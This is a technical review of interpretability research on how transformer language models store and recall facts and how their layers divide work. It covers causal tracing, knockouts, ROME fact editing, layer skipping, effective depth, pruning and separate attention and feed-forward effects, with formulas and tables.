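GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models with similar designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each. They repeated causal tracing, severing and a knockout of five consecutive layers. For the knockout, they loosened the attributes rate to also count words close enough in meaning to one on the subject's list, as "laptop" is to "computer".

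Most GPT and Llama models behaved as expected from the earlier work. But in models based on Qwen, restoring early attention updates at the subject's last token brought back much of the answer, and knocking out early attention sharply lowered the share of associated words. The severing test on the same models gave the opposite result. The next table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

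| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues trust feed-forward knockout more than blocking attention. They argue that information blocked on one attention route can reach its destination by another, whereas severing a feed-forward layer at a token stops that layer from processing the token.

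A further reason may be that the severing test tends to understate attention in any model, including the GPT-2 XL that Meng and colleagues studied. The test restores one clean vector while the rest of the subject stays noisy. A feed-forward layer works only on the vector at its own token, so once that vector is clean, the layer's output is largely clean too, and severing it removes useful information. Attention also draws on the subject's other tokens, which are still noisy, so it has little clean information to add and severing it has little effect. In a knockout, the whole input is clean, so zeroing attention removes everything it normally adds.

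The role of early attention in Qwen is less clear. It could be necessary for recall without storing any facts if it joins the tokens of a name, but joining tokens can't be the whole explanation. When Choe and colleagues repeated causal tracing with single-token subjects, early attention still had a larger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT models. They report only causal tracing for these subjects, so the knockout result could still depend partly on longer names.

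Severing feed-forward layers removed over 80% of the effect in the small Qwen model, about as much as in Llama, so the results don't show that Qwen keeps its facts in attention instead of feed-forward layers. It seems more likely that recall in Qwen needs both.

The family pattern has exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout, unlike the other Llama models, and one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Models that DeepSeek made by further training Llama or Qwen models mostly resembled the model they came from, so the pattern probably forms during the original training. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward layer width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained which models rely on attention.

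### Putting early updates back

A knockout shows that a model needs certain feed-forward updates. If those updates contain facts, adding them to a model that lacks them should improve its answers. Researchers can test this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, because many are built by adding an image encoder to an existing text model.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on questions about famous people, places and objects. Each question had two versions, one with a picture of the subject and one with its name. The version with the name went to the text model that the vision-language model was built on, if there was one. The researchers kept only pictures that the vision-language model had identified correctly, but factual recall was still less accurate with pictures for 11 of the 14 models. LLaVA-1.5-7B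 answered 19% of the questions correctly from pictures, while its original text model answered 30% correctly from names.

Models that lose accuracy with pictures may be recognising the subject too late. If a model identifies a picture as the Perito Moreno Glacier only in its middle layers, the early feed-forward layers that would have added "Argentina" have already run. Results from linear probes support this explanation. In three LLaVA models, the probes could identify what a picture showed only from the middle-to-late layers onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, the probes worked well at every layer.

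To test the idea causally, the researchers took 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong but its text model got right. They ran the text model on the subject's name, saved its early feed-forward outputs, and inserted them into the vision-language model. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%. Copying the model's own later vectors back into earlier layers, so that it could attempt recall again, corrected 13%.

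This supports the early feed-forward account, since the inserted vectors came only from feed-forward layers. But the 35% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the insertion point by estimating where insertion would most favour the text model's answer, and they reported the range of layers that worked best. The relevant gain over random positions is 19 percentage points, and most answers stayed wrong.

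The inserted outputs may have identified the subject as well as adding facts, an ambiguity that also affects causal tracing. The copying experiment does not clearly resolve it. If late recognition were the only problem, copying the recognised subject into earlier layers should have fixed more answers, unless those layers were also too late for recall. That may be the case in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the researchers copied from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23.

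Some indirect support comes from asking the models to reason in words before answering, which lets a model write down the subject's name so that it passes through all the layers as text. Venhoff and colleagues found that this raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy on pictures from 36% to 48%, but raised its text model's accuracy only from 41% to 45%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 19% to 18%.

### How many layers a fact needs

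The knockouts remove a block of layers at once, so they can't show which of those layers are needed to recall a particular fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers needed. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German".

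The search begins by finding the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. The researchers take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer and use them in place of the subject's vectors in every higher layer. The rest of the model runs normally. The earliest layer whose vectors still let the model answer "German" is the first sufficient layer.

They then test which of the layers up to that point the subject can skip. They first run the model on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates's mother tongue, and save Gates's vectors. Suppose layer 9 is the first sufficient layer. The search sends Merkel's embedding straight into a higher layer and fills the skipped layers with Gates's vectors. If a jump to layer 5 produces "English" but a jump to layer 4 still produces "German", the search adds layer 4 to the path. From layer 4's output, it again jumps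 as far as it can, perhaps to layer 8, and continues until the subject's vector is sufficient. The layers where it stopped form a minimal path.

| Average over prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| First sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
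| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The subject typically has to pass through several layers, nearly all of them early, which rules out the idea that a single layer looks up the fact. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama. Qwen's paths skip two layers on average, while Llama's skip only 0.7, and two-thirds of Llama's paths skip none. The usual minimal path in Llama is therefore the first five or six layers in order.

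The alternative paths come from the same search without the requirement to finish by the first sufficient layer. They are longer, skip many early layers and end in much deeper ones. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. This redundancy resembles the self-repair that other researchers found when they removed components at the last token. But the experiment forces the model onto these paths, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether an undisturbed model ever uses them.

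The layer where the alternative paths end also depends on the method. When skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's earlier vector instead of Gates's vectors, the paths were about as long as before, but the alternative ones ended three to four layers later. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems to depend less on the method than their location does.

The main limitation for the accumulation account is that the search treats each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as one unit. A layer on the path may retrieve part of the fact, or it may only prepare the subject so that a later layer can retrieve it, or convert the result into a form that attention can use.

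The researchers checked whether the paths pass through a stage where the model has clearly identified the subject. They inserted vectors from each path into a different prompt that invites the model to name and describe something. Llama produced the subject's full name for only 12.9% of the paths, and Qwen for 9.1%. A subject's vector can therefore support the right answer even when this method can't read a name from it, though the vector may still identify the subject in some other form.

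### Locating a fact and editing it

If facts sit in particular feed-forward layers, it should be possible to change a fact by changing those weights. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. Here the key is the list of all the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's whole update. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds the key k\* that the layer computes for "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer writes it. In the simplest case, the new matrix is

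W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*·k\*)

The new matrix maps the key k\* to exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by (k·k\*)/(k\*·k\*), so a subject whose key is orthogonal to the Space Needle's is unaffected. The full method also adjusts for keys that are common in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs less.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for virtually all edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For prompts about related subjects, the right answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits to the middle layers at the subject's last token worked best on average, which matched the causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored in those layers.

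Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the match holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many appeared to depend on layers well outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

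rewrite score = (P after editing − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are, a stronger tracing effect at a layer should go with a higher score there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

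Those percentages alone would be weak evidence, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and the tracing results still added no more than about three percentage points.

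The most natural explanation is that an edit doesn't have to replace the stored fact. ROME searches for a new value that produces the desired answer, and a large enough update can override what other layers write. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Hochman and colleagues add that recall requires several steps, so an edit can work by changing any step the subject has to pass through. On either view, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it did so before the edit.

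This weakens one of the original arguments that facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers, but it doesn't affect the knockout evidence. It also fits a version of the accumulation account in which many layers add to the same total. If later layers use only the sum, it matters little which layer contributed each part.

The token at which a model processes a fact is easier to identify than the layer. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to trace the features behind 1,000 facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half of the features that mattered were at the last token of the prompt, and over three-quarters were there or at the last token of the subject. So the subject's last token is still a sensible place to look for stored facts in newer models, although more of the relevant feed-forward activity is at the end of the prompt.

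### Why associations keep rising

In Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's vector is usually sufficient for the answer after five or six of the 32 layers. In GPT-2 XL, however, the attributes rate at the subject's token keeps rising until far into the upper half of the model. It is unclear why later layers would keep adding associations if the vector is already sufficient.

The results may differ partly because they come from different models. Geva and colleagues ran a test on GPT-2 that closely resembles Hochman's. They gave attention early vectors for the subject in all later layers, and the number of extractions fell by up to half. But their measure was also stricter. They counted an extraction only when a single attention update had the answer as its top word, whereas Hochman and colleagues required only that the model get the answer right in the end, which several weaker contributions may be enough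 to achieve.

A "sufficient" vector is often not enough by itself. In the test that finds the first sufficient layer, the layers below it still contain Angela Merkel's normal vectors. When Hochman and colleagues replaced those with vectors for someone else and kept only the sufficient vector, from its own layer upwards, Llama answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Attention evidently collects some of the necessary information from the subject's earlier vectors, before the subject reaches its sufficient state.

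The sufficient vector may not contain the answer. The rest of the model includes attention heads whose weights link subjects to answers, so a vector that identifies Merkel might be enough for the model to produce "German". In some cases the vector would not need to identify her, since a model could guess "German" from the look of the name. Finding a sufficient vector at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the feed-forward layers have retrieved the fact by then.

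The late rise may be partly a measurement effect. Vocabulary projection can miss associations in early layers, so later layers may be translating these associations into output terms rather than retrieving new ones. Geva and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate also rises in the last few layers, where projection is more reliable. But translation would explain why zeroing early feed-forward layers destroys associations that become visible only in much later layers.

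Another possibility is that later layers retrieve more, but for other purposes. Each prompt tests recall of one fact, while the attributes rate covers everything associated with the subject. The model also has to predict the word right after the name. Text about Mark Messier often mentions hockey, so raising the scores of hockey words helps with that prediction, even if no later token uses them. Late layers generally have little influence on later tokens, so much of the late rise could serve only to predict the next word.

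One could test these explanations by freezing a subject's vectors at the layer that is sufficient for one question, then asking the model many other questions about that subject. If later layers retrieve further facts that the model needs, it should get some of those questions wrong. If they only translate, or only help to predict the next word, it should still answer most of them correctly.

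## The size, direction and removal of whole-layer updates

The recall experiments follow one fact at a time. To compare layers more generally, researchers have measured the size and direction of each layer's whole update, and the effect of removing it, on other kinds of text.

### Two numbers for each update

Let x be the stream as it reaches a layer and u the layer's update, with the attention and feed-forward parts added together. Writing |x| for the length of x,

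relative size = |u| / |x|

cosine = (u·x) / (|u| |x|)

Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the update is (−3, 4). The update has length 5, so its relative size is 0.5. The dot product u·x is −30, and dividing it by 5 × 10 gives a cosine of −0.6.

Researchers usually read a negative cosine as erasing, a positive one as strengthening what is there, and zero as writing something new. This update erases 3 of the stream's 10 units, but it also writes 4 units in a direction where the stream had nothing, so it adds more than it removes. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when a layer combines erasing or strengthening with writing, the cosine doesn't show the new content. At least for a single token, though, you can calculate the new part from the relative size and the cosine together. As a share of the stream's length, it is the relative size times √(1 − cosine²), here 0.4.

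A cosine of zero can mislead too. If the stream is (5, 5) and the update is (−3, 3), the cosine is zero, even though the first number falls from 5 to 2 and the second rises from 5 to 8. A real stream contains many features, and the cosine reflects only the update's net effect on their sum.

An update can be important even if its relative size is small. If the score for "cat" is 10 and the score for "dog" is 9.9, an update that adds 0.2 to the score for "dog" has a relative size of about 0.014, but it changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

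### Why the stream outgrows its updates

*Attention Residuals* pointed out that an update of fixed size makes up less and less of a growing stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how fast this happens. If every update has length 1 and points in an independent random direction, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths plus cross terms that average out to zero. The expected squared length after L updates is therefore L, and the stream is about √L long. After 100 updates, the stream has a length of about 10, so the next update is only about a tenth as long. It would need a length of about 10 to overwrite the stream.

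A layer's update doesn't automatically grow with the stream, because each layer works on a normalised copy of it. Training can compensate by enlarging a late layer's weights, but most training also uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

Normalisation also makes late layers less sensitive to what earlier layers added. An extra vector of length 1 changes the normalised copy by up to a tenth if the stream has length 10, but by at most a hundredth if the stream has length 100, so the layer's output barely changes in the second case.

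*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes weak deep layers in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families to this design, known as pre-layer normalisation. According to the paper, the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, and the derivative of the deep layers approaches the identity, so they pass on any change in their input almost unaltered. The preprint described nearly half of the layers as less effective than expected, while the conference version says only that deeper layers are much less effective than expected.

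Exponential growth in the residual stream's length would not by itself weaken late layers, because their updates can grow at the same rate. Late layers weaken only if their updates grow more slowly than the stream, so one has to measure both.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models that differ only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The deeper models had more variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective and more redundant on average.

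How much a model uses its late layers depends on how it is trained as well as on how its residual stream grows. LayerNorm Scaling, one proposed correction for that growth, divides the normalised input of layer l by √l. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no benefit from it on three measures of depth use, and the computation seemed to move towards earlier layers. By contrast, models that gained layers during training mostly used their later layers more.

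Weak late layers can still improve a model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with ordinary pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512, whereas models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

### A change halfway up Llama 3.1 70B

The most detailed measurements come from the May 2025 study by Csordás and colleagues, who mostly tested the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Unless they state otherwise, they used ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier work had found that removing layers disrupted it more easily than any other task.

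The size of the updates relative to the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention. The updates grew in absolute terms, but more slowly than the stream.

The cosine changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a short stretch, then mostly negative until it turned positive around the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model stops erasing features there and starts strengthening existing ones.

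The negative stretch agrees with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers partly oppose each other in the first two-thirds of many models. Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons tend to strengthen what they detect in the early-middle layers and weaken it in the final layers. Both results can hold despite the apparent conflict, because Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's output with what that neuron detects, and counted weak and strong neurons equally. A layer whose neurons strengthen many small features can still shrink the largest part of the stream.

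These two measurements show where the layers' behavior changes, but not what purpose the change serves. As the example with (−3, 4) shows, layers with negative cosines could be adding a lot of new content, which is what the accumulation account predicts for the first half. In the second half, small updates with positive cosines leave less room for new content, but still some. With a relative size of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.5, about 87% of the update's length would still lie in new directions.

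### Skipping a layer

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice. In the second run they skipped one layer, passing its input straight to the next, and recorded how much every later layer's update changed:

change = |normal update − update after the skip| / |normal update|

If a later layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped, the difference has length 3 and the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure is the largest such change over all tokens and prompts, since a deep computation might happen only rarely.

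Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as much. The upper layers therefore matter for the output but depend little on one another.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only after that point. Skipping layers in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Later tokens hardly use what these layers add at earlier tokens.

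The architecture explains part of this. A later token can pick up a layer's output only through attention in a higher layer, so the last layer can't influence later tokens' vectors, and the layers just below it can do so only through the few layers above them. But layer 45 has 35 layers above it, so this limit can't explain a sharp drop near the middle.

Skipping layers is the most informative test in the study because it intervenes in the computation. Taking the maximum effect also strengthens the negative result, since a small maximum rules out a large effect anywhere in the sample. However, the sample has only ten problems and could miss a rare use of the upper layers. Large changes are harder to interpret than small ones, because a later layer's output may change either from missing input or from compensating for the skipped layer.

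A related test subtracts one layer's update from the input of a single later layer and leaves everything else unchanged. This shows which pairs of layers are directly linked. Only a few links were strong, and some of these were between layers far apart, as one would expect from mechanisms that involve several layers and tokens.

The results support a version of the accumulation account in which earlier and later layers do different work. Subject enrichment has to happen at one token and be useful at a later one, and in Llama only the first half of the layers does much computation that later tokens use. The second half mostly adjusts the current prediction, which is closer to iterative inference.

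### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps inside the stream, later steps should happen in higher layers, because each one needs the result of the one before. To test this, Csordás and colleagues erased a token at a chosen layer by replacing its vector with an average vector from other text, then checked how much the answer changed. The highest layer at which erasing a token still changes the answer shows how long the model keeps using that token.

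In arithmetic problems, all the numbers and operators stayed important until about the middle of the model, and those needed for later steps didn't stay important longer than the others. The results were less clear for questions that chain two facts, but the second half of the model again hardly used the question's tokens.

For a larger comparison they defined a depth score. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, then

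depth score = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

which is the average layer number, weighted by effect. In a three-layer model with effects 2, 1 and 1, the score is (2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. With effects 1, 1 and 2, it is 2.25. They calculated the score for questions that chain different numbers of facts, from a set called MQuAKE, and for competition maths problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. It didn't rise with either.

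This is evidence against a general shift to higher layers on harder problems, but weaker evidence that models never compose results in the residual stream. A hard maths problem comes with a longer written solution, and each step can be about as simple as a step in an easy problem. The harder problem would then take more tokens rather than more layers. An average over layers can also hide a change in a few of them.

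In the last test, the researchers checked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's vectors from the small model's and measured the error. Each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the layer at about the same relative depth in the small one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

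The maps show that the two models go through similar stages in a similar order, but they are weaker evidence that the deeper model does nothing new. It could follow the same order and do more at each stage, and even the best-matching layer may leave part of the vector unpredicted. Both models also process the same text, so their vectors would share much of their content anyway. Csordás and colleagues note that they compared only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time.

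Qwen 3 32B was an exception to several of these patterns. It used all its layers, and the early ones mattered less than the late ones. Up to about layer 40, its layers hardly built on what earlier layers had written at previous tokens. After that, almost everything written before became important, and one layer collected most of it. So even among models of the same general design, the change in what layers do isn't always at the midpoint.

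Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, those with more layers scored higher, even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and of the feed-forward layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that similar layers average out one another's errors, which would let extra layers help without adding new kinds of computation.

### How many layers count as effective?

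In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) measured these patterns in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways. The first is the layer where the cosine between the update and the stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use vocabulary projection to compare a layer's prediction with the final one. One is the layer where the projected prediction has come halfway to the final prediction, and the other is the layer where the top five words of the two predictions begin to overlap by more than 0.3.

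The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers, for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

| Parameters (layers) | Cosine turns positive | Halfway to final prediction | Top-five overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion (28) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion (28) | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion (48) | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion (64) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Down each column, the share changes little with model size, so a deeper model has more effective layers but also more of the others, which is the paper's main result. The share depends more on the measure than on the model. In the largest model, over a quarter of the layers come after the effective ones when measured by the cosine, but only a twentieth do when measured by the overlap.

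Some individual values are unreliable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, effective depth by the halfway measure is 7% of the layers on GSM8K, but 75% and 89% on two other sets of problems. Hu and colleagues call the projection measures somewhat unstable.

They also compared the Qwen models with versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning before answering. These versions are much better at hard problems, but their effective depth was about the same. Effective depth was also similar for everyday common-sense questions and high-school competition maths. Reasoning in text seems to help by giving the model more passes through its layers, one for each extra token, rather than by changing what happens within a pass.

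The term "effective" is stronger than the evidence supports, because it implies that every layer after the turning point does little. In Llama, skipping those layers changed the current prediction about as much as skipping earlier ones.

### Deleting, swapping and pruning

Long before these measurements, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first made a model's predictions only very slightly worse.

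A year later, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* extended the test to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers deleted layers and also swapped adjacent ones, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. But deleting or swapping the first layer was disastrous. Swapping the last two layers was also disastrous in Pythia models, though GPT-2 models mostly tolerated it.

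The first layer may be special because it works almost like part of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer's input depends only on the current token. Without that layer, the rest of the model receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

In the middle layers, swapping adjacent layers did less harm than deleting layers. This suggests that a layer's update is still useful when the layer runs one step early or late. That would be consistent with layers that each add their own associations, and equally with layers that do similar work and average out their errors. It doesn't fit a strict chain in which every layer needs the result of the one just below.

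These models were small by today's standards. The measure could also miss a lost ability, because much of ordinary text is easy to predict and a model without that ability can still predict almost as many tokens correctly.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that the measured effect of removing a layer depends on how the model is scored. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. When they only compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, the early layers alone seemed vital. When the model had to write out its answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also did serious harm.

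If removing a layer spoils one token in a hundred, a question that takes a single token to answer goes wrong 1% of the time, but a written solution of 200 tokens has only a 13% chance of containing no spoiled tokens (0.99 to the power of 200). Not every spoiled token ruins a solution, but the risk grows with length. A large drop in accuracy on written answers therefore shows that the model depends on the layer, but not that the layer does the reasoning.

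The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short text, removing an early layer lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a later one had almost no effect. Looking up the value paired with a given key also depended on the first few layers, where removal lowered the score by up to 80 points. On multiple-choice maths the losses were small, at most 6 points by ordinary accuracy, but removing middle layers caused them too.

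Removing late layers lowered accuracy most on GSM8K with written solutions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell sharply without layer 6, 23 or 35, and the largest drops were more than 50 points. Song and colleagues then removed attention heads from layer 35 one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 60 points when they removed any one of a few heads, but removing most heads made no difference.

They call these reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the model's last, and its output goes straight into the scores for the next token, so damage there could just as well break the format of the answer or stop the model from finishing it. When they ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, performance on GSM8K depended mainly on the shallow and middle layers, and the deep ones did more to stabilise the result. The claim that reasoning relies on deep layers therefore fits Qwen3-8B better than Llama.

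The pruning study calls deep layers indispensable, while the skipping study finds that they build little on one another. Both can be right, because a model can need a layer at every step without using that layer's output in any later computation. Csordás and colleagues agree that the upper layers matter for the current prediction, and a model makes such a prediction for every token it writes.

### A task with a countable number of steps

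In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short family stories to control how much computation a single token needs. Maths difficulty levels and long written answers don't give good control over this. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the text breaks off after "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to answer "daughter" in one token. This story has two steps, or hops, and others had up to ten, with 100 stories for each number of hops.

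They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters. They used vocabulary projection on the last token to find the layer where the right answer began to appear. In most of the smaller models, this layer was the same for all stories. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answer began to appear several layers earlier for the easy stories.

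The researchers also used activation patching to follow information between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then copied a single vector from the original story into the changed one and measured how much of the original answer came back:

recovery = (lead after patching − lead in changed story) / (lead in original story − lead in changed story)

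where "lead" is the score of the original answer minus that of the new one. If the lead is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. When patching the changed word no longer brings the answer back, other tokens have already picked up the information.

In longer stories, the information reached other tokens at lower layers. The models spread the work over more layers mostly by starting earlier rather than finishing later. Starting earlier would not raise the depth score, which would rise only if the work moved to higher layers. In one set of stories, the information also reached the last token earlier, but that result didn't hold when the relations were more varied.

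Curth and colleagues call the evidence from these pretrained models limited. The patching used about 30 stories for each combination of model and length. Many of the smaller models were also bad at the task, so there may have been little multi-step computation to find in them.

Training on the task made the effect clearer. When the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, the answers to harder stories appeared at higher layers, and the models used much more of their depth to combine relations. But these models could no longer handle ordinary language, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and coped with longer stories. Their answers appeared at about the same layer for every story length, though mixing information between tokens still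 took more layers in harder stories.

A transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems. Ordinary language modelling may leave few layers free for this, because the early layers assemble words and the late ones prepare the output. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that models trained on arithmetic from scratch used more depth for later steps, but that further training of an existing Llama model changed very little.

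Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu's study missed such differences because it averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. That seems plausible, although the results also differ in scale. A shift of a few layers at one token, in some of the larger models, could leave the average almost unchanged.

### Attention and feed-forward updates apart

Whole-layer measurements can't say whether the feed-forward part is responsible for what a layer does. Two studies from late 2026 separate the parts.

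Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how varied the vectors of a prompt's tokens are at each layer. The method subtracts the average vector, finds the main directions in which the tokens differ, and calculates the share p_i of the total variation along each one. The effective rank is then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is 2 if the tokens differ equally along two directions, and about 1.4 if 90% of the variation lies along one of them.

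In multiple-choice prompts, the effective rank fell to a minimum and then rose again in all 14 models tested. Eliasof calls this minimum a mid-layer bottleneck, but in Qwen2.5-7B it came only about a tenth of the way through the layers. In a test of two models on three sets of questions, attention raised the effective rank at the bottleneck by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward layer lowered it by 6.6%. The directions were the same for both models and all three sets.

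This is the reverse of what one might expect, since attention mixes tokens, which could make them more alike, while a feed-forward layer that retrieves different associations for each token should make them more varied. But effective rank can fall while content grows. If a feed-forward layer makes one token's vector far longer than the rest, most of the variation lies along that vector's direction, whatever else the layer added. Differences in length can't fully explain the result, however. When Eliasof rescaled every token's vector to the same length, a minimum between the first and last layers still appeared in 91% of cases, down from almost 100% before rescaling.

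The result describes variety among the tokens of one prompt at one depth. It shows that the two parts of a layer can have opposite effects, which measuring only their sum would hide. It doesn't show how much information any single token's vector contains, so it neither confirms nor refutes subject enrichment.

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, instead set either all attention updates or all feed-forward updates to zero from a chosen layer upwards in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. They then measured the new rank of the model's original top word and the change in entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. The table, which numbers layers from 0, gives some of their results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when".

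| Removed from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without feed-forward | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without feed-forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The results for this prompt support Nishikawa and colleagues' conclusion that choosing the final word depends more directly on the feed-forward layers than on attention, but only when the removals start low in the model. Removing every feed-forward update from layer 10 upwards left the original word in second place, whereas removing every attention update from the same layers left it ninth. The upper feed-forward layers did control the model's confidence, since removing their updates changed the entropy several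 times as much as removing the attention updates.

That pattern is consistent with the idea that early feed-forward layers supply content and later ones adjust the probabilities. However, it comes from one prompt on a small model, and the researchers show detailed results for only two prompts.

They also tested at which layer the tokens before the last one stop needing attention. They switched attention off at those tokens from a chosen layer upwards, left it on at the last token, and read the prediction at two of the earlier tokens. Switching it off from a higher layer generally did less damage, but the decrease was not steady. At the word "recognition", the entropy changed by 7.8 when attention was switched off from layer 1, by 0.8 from layer 3, by 2.8 from layer 6 and by 0.2 from layer 23.

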